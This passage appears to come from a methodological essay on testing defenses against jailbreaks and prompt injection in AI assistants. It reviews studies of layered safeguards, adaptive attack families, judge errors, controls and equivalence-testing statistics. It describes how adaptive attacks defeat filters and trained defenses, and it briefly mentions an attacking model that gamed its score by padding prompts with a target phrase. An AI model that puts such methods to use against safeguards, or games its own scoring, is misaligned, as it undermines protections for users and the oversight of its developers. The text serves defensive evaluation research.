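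Account bans reduce the number of attempts an attacker can make. In the study by Deep and colleagues, breaking the toughest prompt defense took about 2,770 attempts. If the provider had suspended each account after 100 suspicious messages, the attacker would have needed 28 accounts. That would stop a casual attacker but only inconvenience a professional. Account bans would do nothing against injected emails, since their author needs no account with the assistant's provider.

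Testers can exclude account bans without noticing. If they give the attacker 500 attempts against a chatbot, they are assuming that the provider will allow them all. Luo and Han (2026) mention in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* that providers may apply stricter filters to accounts with repeated violations. They saw this as an obstacle to consistent measurement, and it was one of their reasons for not concentrating on the most advanced models. That choice was sensible for their experiment, but it left out a defense that some companies use.

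### Combinations

Developers rarely rely on one defense. Twelve defenses can form 2<sup>12</sup> − 1 = 4,095 combinations of one or more, and testing one combination a day would take more than eleven years. The total rises to about 1.3 billion if the order of the defenses matters, or to about 16.8 million if order does not matter but each defense has three possible settings when present.

If each defense only blocks or admits a message, and a message gets through only when every defense admits it, then an attack that beats all twelve defenses together also beats every smaller combination. One successful attack on the full stack therefore covers all 4,095 combinations for that attack goal. But the full stack may refuse so many harmless requests that it falls below the utility floor. In that case, a tester should attack the largest stacks that stay above the floor.

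Breaking each defense separately does not show that the stack will break, because each attack may fail against a different layer. Deep and colleagues combined the five defenses that had failed on their own, leaving out the program that blocked replies. Of 5,000 attacks on this stack, 23 leaked the chatbot's name or fragments of its instructions, and none leaked a secret. This was a single run, so it is modest evidence, but it is in tension with the paper's statement that every defense relying on the model eventually broke. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks kept working against several filters combined, but their main experiments tested each defense separately.

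The shortcut also fails when a defense changes a message instead of blocking it, because the next defense receives a different message. Luo and Han applied two methods of adding safety text to a prompt, one after the other, and tested both orders. One order cut attack success by an average of 21.9% and the other by 30.5%, although the second also made the model's ordinary answers worse.

#### Do layers fail together?

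People who recommend layered safeguards usually hope that one will catch what another misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested this with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model with weak safety training. For each of 100 harmful requests, they ran an automated search for jailbreaks three times against each safeguard, for a total of 300 attempts per safeguard.

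Without any safeguard, 74% of attempts succeeded. A guard model, which is an LLM trained to recognize unsafe prompts and replies, cut this to 3%. One other safeguard cut it to 65%, and the remaining five made no clear difference.

The researchers then measured how often the same requests got past both safeguards in a pair, using a correlation that is 1 if the two fail on exactly the same requests and 0 if their failures are unrelated. For the fifteen pairs without the guard model, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. On its own, that looks like strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

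But Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the attack repeatedly with no safeguard, and the correlation between two such runs averaged 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded that average by more than 0.026, which is less than the 0.094 spread among the three estimates behind it. Much of the agreement arose because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, and adjusting for this removed 71% of the average correlation. The researchers found no evidence that any particular pair of safeguards shared a flaw, but they also did not find that the safeguards fail independently.

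Multiplying the failure rates of individual safeguards can greatly underestimate how many attacks will beat them in combination. The six safeguards other than the guard model each let through between 65% and 75% of attacks when used alone. If they had failed independently, about 14% of attacks would have beaten all six. When the researchers attacked the assembled stack, 57% succeeded, which is only slightly better than the 65% for the strongest of the six alone.

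Counting the requests on which all six had failed separately gave a better prediction, 47%, but it was still too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards. Luck in the attackers' searches probably explains part of it, because a similar gap (72% measured, 65% predicted) appeared with two safeguards that only block prompts and so cannot interact in that way.

Adding the guard model reduced attack success against the full stack to 2%, too close to the 3% for the guard alone to show any benefit from the other six safeguards. The stack also refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused, while the model alone refused 8. On Llama-2-7b, a model with stronger safety training, all 300 attacks on the full stack failed, but so did all 100 harmless requests. Any reasonable utility floor would exclude both stacks from the defense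 set.

The guard model's strength also depended on the attacker. When an LLM reworded the harmful requests, 19% got past the guard instead of 3%, with about a thirtieth of the search effort.

Luo and Han's results are more encouraging. They considered 15 defenses against jailbreaks and looked for good combinations, first among defenses that act at the same stage and then across stages. Their most secure stack had two filters on the input, a step that rewrote the prompt, and three filters on the output. On two older models it cut the success of five attacks by an average of 97.4%, compared with 79.9% for the best single defense, but a measure of the quality of ordinary answers fell by about 9%. On two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the reductions were 100% and 96.3%, and the stack rejected about 8% of harmless prompts chosen because they resemble harmful ones.

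The two studies differ most in their attackers. Alotaibi and Ahmed searched for attacks that could beat the specific stack of defenses they were testing. Luo and Han chose attacks that did well against undefended models, and they acknowledge that this may have missed attacks aimed at particular defenses. Luo and Han's figures are good evidence that layers stop attacks already in circulation, but weaker evidence that layers stop an attacker who studies the stack first. Luo and Han also did not search every combination, and two defenses that look mediocre alone might work well together. Both studies covered only single-message jailbreaks, so neither shows how well layers protect an assistant that reads email.

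### Writing the rule before the results

Testers should publish the inclusion rule before they run any attacks. For the email assistant, it might read:

> The defense set contains every defense against prompt injection that someone described publicly before January 1, 2026, that a tester can install on an email assistant, and that still lets the assistant complete at least 90% of a fixed list of office tasks. Limits on permissions count, and so does human approval if the assistant asks for it no more than five times a day. Combinations of two or three defenses count if a developer or researcher has recommended them.

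Some defenses that fit the intent of such a rule will still be excluded. The testers should list them and give the reasons, so that readers can see how much the exclusions narrow the claim.

| Left out | Reason | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Defenses whose code did not run after two days' work | Rebuilding them would take months | Whether any of them works |
| Account bans | The attacker sends email and has no account | Whether bans stop jailbreaks |
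| Combinations of four or more defenses | There are too many to attack | Whether a larger stack would hold |

Plans sometimes have to change after testing starts. Alotaibi and Ahmed wrote down their main comparisons in advance. They later added a pair of safeguards because one they had planned to compare proved impossible to measure, and they reported the change. They also kept a pair that was less informative than they had hoped, because they thought dropping it after seeing the result would be worse.

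Finally, the people who build defenses should get a chance to say what the testers have missed. Before submitting their paper, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defenses and offered to share code or examples of the attacks. The developers of twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. Testers of a universal claim should make contact earlier, while they can still add a defense or correct its settings. They can set a deadline for nominations and promise to test every defense that meets the rule. They should publish any nomination they reject, along with their reason.

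## Giving each defense a strong attack and a fair trial

A defense can look better than it is when the attack is weak, or worse when the test is careless. *The Attacker Moves Second* deals mainly with weak attacks. Nasr and colleagues released it in October 2025 and later published it at USENIX Security 2026, a computer security conference. The developers of most of the twelve defenses it covers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had typically tried a fixed list of known attacks or an automated attack that they had not adapted to the defense.

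### What happened to the twelve defenses

| Group | Defense | Idea | Adaptive success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Mark off trusted text from untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Add a prompt that a program has tuned against known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Train the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
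| Training | StruQ | Train the model against prompt injections | Every case tried |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Train the model against prompt injections | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | Classify text as safe or unsafe | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | The same | 94% |
| Filter | Model Armor | The same | 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | The same | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | See whether incoming text stops a model from repeating a secret | Over 80% |
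| Hidden check | MELON | Rerun the assistant without the user's request and compare its actions | 89% |

The last column gives the share of attack goals reached, except for Data Sentinel, where it is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker wanted. The figures for the filters and MELON come from assistants running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often. Those in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The reported success rate against MetaSecAlign was 2% on the same tasks, and PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped all the fixed attacks.

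The gap also depends on the model behind the defense. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting let through 28% of the ready-made attacks and 99% of the adaptive ones. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting stopped all the ready-made attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded 47% of the time. They succeeded 49% of the time against PIGuard on the same model. If defeat means reaching at least half of the goals, neither GPT-5 Mini result counts as a defeat, but with about 80 goals, neither is clearly below half. Nasr and colleagues believe that adaptive attacks would also have a high success rate on GPT-5 Mini with a larger budget, but they did not test this.

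They used four families of attack that all repeat the same cycle. The attacker proposes some text, scores how close it came to working, keeps the best attempts and builds on them.

- Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes in wording would make the desired reply more likely. The researchers consider these unreliable for language models and used them only on RPO.
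- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking LLM by rewarding it for progress against the defense.
- Search attacks have one LLM rewrite promising attempts while another rates them from 1 to 10. These stopped after 800 queries to the system.
- Human attackers write and revise the text themselves.

For the last family, the researchers held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions but did not know whether a defense was in place. They beat every challenge. As a group, they succeeded in all 29 scenarios that both they and the search attack tried, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them.

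That comparison favors people because it sets the combined efforts of up to several hundred participants against a single run of the search. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Still, a tester using only automated attacks would have recorded as unbroken about nine scenarios that somebody could break.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing defenses against fixed lists of attacks is misleading, and that nobody should call a defense robust if it fails against any adaptive attack. They still see some value in filters, which stop unsophisticated attackers. They also warn that their attack success rates may not be comparable across defenses, because they kept each defense's original type of test. Success meant getting a chatbot to produce harmful text in one test, getting an assistant to take an action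 in another, and making a model print a chosen phrase in the test of StruQ. The table therefore does not show that Circuit Breakers is a worse defense than PIGuard.

The results also don't show that every defense fails. The researchers skipped defenses such as CaMeL, which make the assistant settle its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They point out that such defenses suit only some tasks. That is a fair objection to using them everywhere, but the study still left out the defenses most likely to withstand its attack.

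### An earlier test on agents

Earlier that year, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar result in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defenses on an agent built on Vicuna-7B and six of the eight on one built on Llama3-8B, both small open models. Each test had 100 attack goals, such as making a payment or stealing health data. Without a defense, ordinary injected instructions succeeded 56% of the time against the first agent and 9% against the second. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time in all fourteen pairings of agent and defense.

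But some of these rates are barely above half. Against a defense that paraphrased incoming text for the Llama agent, 54 of 100 attacks succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 63%. The attack clearly works, but it might succeed on fewer than half of a new set of goals.

Protect AI's detector and the repeated user request appear in both studies, so the two studies together cover at most eighteen different defenses, not twenty. Zhan and colleagues gave their attacker complete access to the agent and the defense, and did not measure how the defenses affected ordinary use. Nasr and colleagues measured this and included larger commercial models, so their study is better evidence about products.

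### Why successes and failures count differently

If an assistant forwards a confidential email and the log confirms it, its defense can be broken in that configuration, even if every later attack fails. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that testers often attack AI systems to obtain this sort of "existence proof", which doesn't require a success rate. Calling the defense *defeated* still requires a success rate and a budget.

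A failed attack may only mean that the attacker was weak. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had LLMs attack other LLMs in 21 scenarios. The success rate was between 0% and 1% when they counted only the attacker's first message, but between 8.3% and 19.0% when the attacker could see each reply and try again for 15 rounds against the same models in the same scenarios. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one found alone.

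A tester can also miss a successful attack by trying only one type. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) audited jailbreak defenses that work on the prompt and found that results for single messages did not predict results for longer conversations on any of six models.

Sometimes a tester cannot mount a proper attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed could not adapt their attack to one of their defenses within their budget, and they report this rather than counting the defense as a survivor. In a test of a universal claim, such a defense belongs in a list of unresolved cases, because counting it as either broken or surviving would bias the result.

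### When success looks too high

A reported success settles the matter only if it is real. Four common problems can inflate the count.

| Problem | How it shows | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic judge marks failures as successes | Judges disagree, or people who read the replies find nothing harmful | Have people label a sample from every pairing of attack and defense |
| The tester sets up the defense badly | It misses old attacks that it used to stop, or blocks ordinary requests | Reproduce the developer's results first, then ask the developer to review the settings |
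| The attacker has unrealistic access | Success falls when the tester removes the access | Repeat the attack with only the access that the threat model allows |
| Success counts over many tries | Few attempts succeed, but attackers reach most goals | Report both rates, and allow as many tries against the undefended system |

#### Judges that make mistakes

Researchers often rely on LLM judges when they have thousands of replies to score. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six such judges with human labels. Of 330 replies that were not plain refusals, people labeled 73 as successful jailbreaks. One widely used judge agreed with people 85.5% of the time, but about 35% of the replies it marked as successes were failures. The best judge marked only 3.9% of the failures as successes. Its developers had created one of the two datasets, but it ranked first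 on both.

Judges can do much worse when an attack distorts the replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four judges were on average slightly better than chance on data with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. All of these replies had already passed a fifth judge, some of them wrongly, so they were harder to judge than average. A judge that works well on an ordinary chatbot may also misjudge the replies of a defended one, so Luo and Han compared their judges with human labels both with and without defenses.

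A judge can also miss real successes. On 600 replies with human labels, the judging system in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect on a measured success rate:

Expected reported rate = *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the true success rate, *t* is the share of true successes that the judge labels correctly, and *f* is the share of failures that it labels as successes. With the leaderboard's error rates, *t* is 0.764 and *f* is 0.023. If the true rate is 50%, the expected reported rate is about 39%, which makes a weak defense look better than it is. If the true rate is 2%, the expected reported rate is about 3.8%, nearly twice the true rate, so the same judge can also make a strong defense look worse.

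The second error becomes more likely with repeated attempts. If an attacker collects 100 harmless replies to one request, and the judge has an independent 2.3% chance of error on each, there is about a 90% chance that it marks at least one as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem in an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the reply that the judge rates most harmful.

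An attacker that learns from its score may start to exploit the scoring. In one test by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model could choose which phrase the target had to print. It learned to fill the prompt with copies of that phrase, which earned a high score without testing the defense. The researchers say they manually verified all their attacks for this reason. To support a claim that no defense works, a person should confirm at least one success against each defense. A strict judge, such as the one in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), is also safer for this purpose because it avoids false successes, though it misses some real ones.

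#### Defenses that never had a chance

Small choices in setting up a defense can decide the result. Zhan and colleagues tested a filter that blocks text a language model finds too improbable, since some automated attacks look like gibberish. Following earlier work, they set the threshold just high enough to let all the original attacks through. A stricter threshold would have blocked more attacks, and perhaps more harmless messages. They also tested a detector that asks an LLM whether a text contains an attack. It caught 34% of ordinary attacks when it ran on Vicuna-7B and 72% on Llama3-8B. Breaking the Vicuna version is therefore weak evidence that a detector built on a current model would fail.

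Testers should tune each defense on separate data, with the utility floor in mind, before they see how it performs against the adaptive attack. If they cannot reproduce the developer's results, either they or the developer may have made an error, and the defense has not had a fair trial until they find out which.

#### Access and repeated tries

Attackers often learn how a defense works, so testers usually assume the attacker knows the design. But an outsider who attacks a company's running system by email cannot read a private model's internal calculations or see a filter's confidence score. The search attack did have access to such scores when Nasr and colleagues used it against filters. Full access is realistic for a published model such as Llama3-8B, because anyone can download it.

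Giving the attacker details of the defense does not always change the verdict. On Llama-3.3 70B, the search attack beat MELON 76% of the time without information about the defense and 95% of the time with full details of how it worked. Both rates are above one half, so at that threshold MELON would count as defeated there even if its design were secret.

Some attackers can also realistically make many tries, but counting many tries can make comparisons between methods misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The first score counted the best of 392 replies to each request, while the second counted a single reply. A method with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

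They then sent each of 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, without any jailbreak and with the model's randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, their judge counted at least one reply as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model with a different judge. An elaborate attack adds little if it works no better than repeating the request, although the attacker still gets the answer.

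### Controls

Any test of a defense needs a *control*, which is the same system with the defense switched off, facing an attack of equal strength. The control shows what the result would have been without the defense. If adaptive attacks achieve 60% of their goals with a defense and ready-made attacks achieve 56% without it, the defense may still have helped, because adaptive attacks might have achieved 95% without it.

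Testing the undefended system can also show that the attack goals are poor. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly forbidden requests about politics and found only one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's rules. An undefended chatbot that answers the other nine has not necessarily broken any rules, so researchers should not count those answers as jailbreaks.

Attacks sometimes succeed more often with a defense than without it. *Breaking the Assumptions* found such a case for every single-message defense it tested, and its largest effect was an increase in attack success. In the contest held by Nasr and colleagues, 9.3% of submissions against one Gemini model succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. A filter that only blocks text should not help attackers, so the difference probably reflects who entered each challenge and how much practice they had. A controlled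 comparison would assign attackers to the two systems at random.

#### Who refused?

When a system has a guardrail in front of a model, either can refuse a harmful request. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted each one's refusals separately. They needed no extra tests to do this, because the guardrail always sends the same refusal message. They sent the system 100 encoded harmful requests for each combination of two models and two encodings. The guardrail blocked 28 to 30 of each 100, and the model refused another 34 to 44, so the guardrail was responsible for 41% to 45% of the refusals.

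When the request arrived as a picture of text, the guardrail blocked nothing and all the refusals came from the model. Attacks succeeded 25% to 48% of the time. When the testers showed the guardrail the original request behind the code, it blocked 98 of 100, and attacks succeeded 1% of the time. A real guardrail would not see the original, because an attacker who encodes a request does not supply it. A tester who showed it to the guardrail would therefore have mistakenly reported an excellent defense.

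Even an accurate count does not show how much harm the guardrail prevented, because the model might have refused the same requests anyway. Measuring that requires a control without the guardrail. In that control, attacks on the encoded requests succeeded 39% to 60% of the time, so the guardrail's actual benefit was 9 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model and the encoding.

#### A defense that works, and harmless inputs

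If every defense in a test fails, the test may be unable to detect a defense that works. Including a defense already known to be at least partly effective guards against this. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) tested defenses against web pages written to slip false claims into the answers of AI search engines. Without a defense, the attacks succeeded 55.7% of the time. Two general-purpose guardrails lowered this by 1.7 and 3.2 percentage points. A small detector that the researchers trained for this attack lowered it by 26.5 points, which shows that the test can detect a useful defense and that the guardrails did little. However, the attackers did not adapt to the detector, so the result does not show that it would withstand attackers who did.

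Testing a defense on harmless inputs shows whether it can tell them from harmful ones. A third guardrail in that study refused 98.4% of outputs based on unaltered web pages when it ran with one of the models, and Zheng and colleagues left that result out of their average. The text guardrail that missed every harmful picture also passed every harmless one. Zhang and colleagues describe it as blind to pictures because it never receives them, so it needs a different remedy from a guardrail that receives pictures but judges them badly.

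PIGuard, the most resistant of the twelve filters, looks less impressive under this control. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the assistant completed 74% of its ordinary tasks with no defense and 39% with PIGuard. Even a 50% utility floor would exclude PIGuard on that model from the defense set.

#### Checking the attack before looking at the result

Testers can also hold the attack to a standard. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) studies models that anyone can download and alter to remove their refusals. The proposed defense trains a model so that, once its refusals are removed, many of its answers to dangerous requests contain a serious error. If the alteration failed, the model would still refuse, and a careless tester might credit the defense for those refusals.

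Russinovich therefore required every attack to pass an acceptance check before anyone assessed the defense. The altered model could refuse at most 20% of a reserved set of requests and give garbled replies to at most 25%, and a judge had to find that it was really complying. If an attack failed the check, Russinovich called for a stronger search rather than crediting the defense. Each defended model also faced an attack derived from that model.

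Attacked models without the defense served as controls. For one model, 73% of the answers were seriously flawed with the defense and 45% without it, so the defense accounted for about 27 points. An attack can pass this check and still not be the best one. When Russinovich combined 64 answers to each request, the attack recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of requests on one defended model and 62.5% on another.

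For the email assistant, a comparable check might require the attack to achieve at least 80% of the attacker's goals against the undefended system. Testers can learn little about a defense from a weaker attack. If no attack can pass because the model itself is very resistant, the testers should say that they cannot assess the defense on that model.

### Repair and retesting

Developers often respond to a successful attack by repairing the defense. If the testers set up the defense incorrectly, they should correct the mistake and start again. Changing the defense itself creates a new version, and the attack still counts as a success against the old one. Banning changes during the test, as the SaTML contest did, keeps the results clear but makes the test less like attacking a real service, whose developer can respond.

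A repaired defense needs a new attack, since the old one may no longer work well against it. Zhan and colleagues tried the attacks they had tuned for one defense on the others, and in most cases an attack did best against the defense it was built for. Replaying old attacks against a new version of a defense would therefore tend to make it look stronger than it is. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) also reports that, in two types of jailbreak, the best single version of the attack failed on requests that other versions could get answered, so a developer who patches against the published version may remain vulnerable to the others.

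Suppose testers reach 130 of 200 goals against the email assistant, and its developer spends two weeks on a repair. The old attacks now reach only 10 of those goals. The testers then study the new version, use their full budget on 200 new goals, and reach 120. The repair has stopped most of the known attacks, which protects users from people who copy them, but it shows little sign of stopping an attacker who adapts. A report that gave only the result for the old attacks would be badly misleading.

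Testers have to set the number of repairs in advance, or a developer could always ask for one more. The test should usually end with an attack, because real attackers can study whatever version is in use. But ending with an attack is too harsh on a service that detects attacks within minutes and updates itself the same day, if attackers need a week to find a new way in. A claim about such a service requires a real-time test in which the developer can respond during the attack.

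## Testing whether a defense makes any difference

In the repair example, attackers who adapted to the email assistant's defense reached 130 of 200 goals before the repair and 120 of 200 new goals after it. Both versions are defeated if defeat means that attackers reach at least half of the goals. But the developer spent two weeks on the repair and will want to know whether it helped against such attackers. The observed success rate fell by 5 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13. The difference is not statistically significant, but a fall of 13 points would mean that the repair stops one in five of the attacks that used to succeed.

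*Beyond “non-significant” results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends equivalence testing to tell whether a non-significant result means there is no meaningful difference or only that the test could not detect one.

### Reversing the assumption

Unlike an ordinary significance test, which assumes that the defense does nothing, an equivalence test starts from the assumption that the defense lowers attack success by at least the equivalence margin. The tester may call the defense ineffective only if the data make that assumption implausible.

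Let *u* be the observed success rate without the defense, *d* the rate with it, and *n* the number of attacks on each side. The estimated reduction is *u* − *d*. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate typically varies by chance from one test to the next, is

SE = √( *u*(1 − *u*)/*n* + *d*(1 − *d*)/*n* )

and the one-sided 95% upper bound on the reduction is

Upper bound = (*u* − *d*) + 1.645 × SE

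The tester rejects the starting assumption if this bound is below the margin. The number 1.645 comes from the bell curve, where 5% of estimates fall more than 1.645 standard errors below the true value. If the true reduction equals the margin, the upper bound will be below the margin only when the estimate is more than 1.645 standard errors too low, which happens in about 5% of tests. If the true reduction is larger, this happens less often. A tester who follows this rule will therefore wrongly call a useful defense ineffective at most about 5% of the time.

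Suppose attackers reach 190 of 200 goals without a defense (95%) and 186 of 200 with it (93%). The estimated reduction is 2 points and the standard error is 2.37 points, so the upper bound on the reduction is 2 + 1.645 × 2.37, or about 5.9 points. With a margin of 10 points, the tester can call the defense ineffective. With a margin of 5 points, the test is inconclusive because the true reduction could be smaller or larger than 5 points.

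Now suppose there are only 20 goals on each side, and attackers reach 19 without the defense and 18 with it. The upper bound on the defense's effect is about 19 percentage points, so the defense could still be stopping almost one attack in five. An ordinary test finds no significant difference in either example, but the larger example is much better evidence that the defense does little.

The formula becomes unreliable when nearly every attack succeeds. If all 200 attacks succeed both with and without the defense, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the tester knew the reduction exactly. A direct calculation gives a better estimate. If the true success rate with the defense were below 98.5%, there would be less than a 5% chance of 200 successes in a row. The rate without the defense cannot exceed 100%, so the reduction is at most about 1.5 points. Even when both rates are this high,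 the effort each success takes may differ greatly with and without the defense.

### One side or two

To show that a defense is ineffective, a tester only has to rule out a fall in attack success as large as the margin, because a defense that makes attacks easier is also useless. To show that it makes no difference in *either* direction, the tester must also rule out a rise that large. The usual method is *two one-sided tests*, or TOST, in which the tester must reject both the hypothesis that attack success falls by at least the margin and the hypothesis that it rises by at least the margin.

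Each test allows a 5% chance of error in one direction. A defense passes both exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval, which leaves out 5% at each end, lies between minus and plus the margin. Running two tests does not double the risk of a false result, because the true change cannot be beyond both limits at once. In the example with 200 goals, the 90% interval runs from a rise of 1.9 points to a fall of 5.9, so the defense also passes the two-sided test with a margin of 10 points.

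A two-sided test matters because some defenses backfire. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, measured three prompt defenses on 400 test cases in which an attacker tries to make an agent use a malicious tool. One defense, which puts markers around the user's task, lowered attack success by 8.2 and 8.5 points in two runs on Qwen3.5-9B but raised it by 18.0 and 20.5 points in two runs on Qwen3-8B. A one-sided test on Qwen3-8B would probably have found the defense ineffective without showing that it helped the attacker.

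An interval can also show that a defense makes a real difference that is too small to matter. The table gives invented results for a margin of 5 points.

| 90% interval for the reduction | Does the defense lower attack success? | Is it ineffective? |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to 3 points | Not shown | Yes |
| 1 to 4 points | Yes | Yes |
| 2 to 9 points | Yes | Not settled |
| 7 to 15 points | Yes | No |
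| −4 to 12 points | Not shown | Not settled |

### How many attacks a test needs

Before testing, the tester can work out how many attacks are likely to settle the matter. For a one-sided test with 80% power, the number needed on each side is about

*n* = [ *u*(1 − *u*) + *d*(1 − *d*) ] × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (margin − true reduction)²

Here *u* and *d* are the success rates the tester expects, and 0.842 is the bell-curve value that gives 80% power. If attacks succeed 95% of the time with or without the defense, and the margin is 5 percentage points, then *n* is 0.095 × 6.18 / 0.0025, or about 235 independent attempts on each side.

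| Success without the defense | True reduction | Margin | Attempts on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 points | 10 points | 59 |
| 95% | 0 points | 5 points | 235 |
| 95% | 0 points | 2 points | 1,469 |
| 95% | 2 points | 5 points | 774 |
| 50% | 0 points | 5 points | 1,237 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of attempts. A defense with a small real effect takes more attempts to classify than one with no effect, because its true reduction is closer to the margin. The test needs the most attempts when success rates are near 50%, because chance makes them vary most there. The two-sided test uses 1.282 instead of 0.842 when the true difference is zero, which raises the number of attempts from 235 to 326.

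Many tests of defenses are too small to show that a defense makes little or no difference. Zhan and colleagues used 100 goals per test, which was enough to show that attacks often succeeded. But if 50 of 100 unpaired attacks succeed with a defense and 50 of 100 succeed without it, the upper bound on the reduction in the success rate is still 11.6 percentage points.

### Choosing the margin before the data

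The margin should depend on what would happen if people stopped using the defense. Suppose an email assistant's users face 1,000 capable attacks a year. A defense that lowers the attack success rate by 5 percentage points stops about 50 of them. A company might drop the defense if it also blocks thousands of genuine messages, whereas a bank whose assistant can make payments probably would not.

People who want to show that nothing works have an incentive to choose a wide margin. The first section's hypothetical defense cut attack success from 95% to 60%. With 200 goals on each side, the upper bound on that reduction is about 41 points, so a margin of 45 points would classify the defense as "ineffective" even though it stops more than a third of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. To limit this freedom in choosing the margin, *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* (Fitzgerald,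 2024) recommends asking independent experts or affected people what the smallest meaningful effect would be, and combining their answers.

A margin in percentage points can mislead when few attacks succeed even without the defense. A fall from 95% to 91% and a fall from 5% to 1% are both 4 points, but the second means that four out of five previously successful attacks now fail. With a margin of 5 points, even a defense that stopped every attack would count as ineffective if only 4% succeeded without it. In such cases, the tester could set the margin as a fraction of the success rate without the defense, such as one fifth, and use a test designed for ratios.

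Testers have to set the margin before they see the result, because otherwise they can always choose one that lets the test succeed. In the main example, a tester who sees an upper bound of 5.9 points could announce a margin of 6. The 5% limit on false declarations holds only if the margin did not depend on the result. Testers can prove that it did not by publishing the margin, with a date, before they run the attacks.

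#### Reporting a bound without a margin

A tester who never chose a margin can still report an *exclusion bound*, which is the largest reduction the data do not rule out. In the main example, the data rule out a reduction of more than about 5.9 points, with 95% confidence. This does not establish that the defense is ineffective, because nobody has said whether a reduction of 5.9 points would matter.

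Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, report a bound of this kind. They tested whether an LLM that scores research proposals and its newer replacement would give closer scores if both were given the same facts. The gap between the versions changed by 0.060 standard deviations, and Zhang and Yang report that the data exclude effects of 0.143 standard deviations or more, the upper end of the 90% interval. A reader who already regards 0.2 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth having can conclude that the facts did not help enough to matter, but the data do not rule out an effect of 0.1.

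### Attacks that are not independent

The formulas so far assume that attacks are independent. In real tests, attacks often share a goal, a model or a random setting, and the tester has to account for that.

#### The same goals on both sides

Testers usually try the same goals with and without the defense, which can make the comparison more precise. Here is one way in which attackers could have reached 190 and 186 of the same 200 goals:

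| | Reached with the defense | Not reached with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reached without the defense | 184 | 6 |
| Not reached without it | 2 | 8 |

Only the eight goals whose outcome changed, six in one direction and two in the other, say anything about the difference. If *b* and *c* stand for those two counts, the reduction is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

SE = √( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n* ) / *n*

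Pairing lowers the standard error here from 2.4 points to 1.4 and the upper bound from 5.9 points to 4.3, so the same totals now pass at a margin of 5. It helps because eight of the goals are hard to reach with or without the defense. If the two systems had resisted entirely different goals, with *b* = 14 and *c* = 10, the bound would be about 6.0 points, slightly worse than without pairing.

Some goals tend to be harder than others. If outcomes on the two sides were as correlated as they were across Alotaibi and Ahmed's repeated runs (0.62), the tester would need about 90 paired goals instead of 235 separate goals on each side.

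#### Several attempts at one goal

Repeating attacks on the same goals adds less information than trying new ones. Suppose each side of the main example had its own 40 goals, with five attempts at each, for the same total of 200 attempts per side. If one attempt at a goal failed, the others would be likely to fail too. If the correlation between attempts at the same goal is 0.6, the variance of each success rate is multiplied by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.6 = 3.4. The 200 attempts then give about as much information as 59 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 5.9 points to 9.2.

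The simplest fix is to calculate one result per goal and treat the goals as the sample. If the claim is about reaching a goal at least once in 500 attempts, each goal already has one outcome, so *n* is the number of goals, however many attempts the attacker made.

#### Differences between runs

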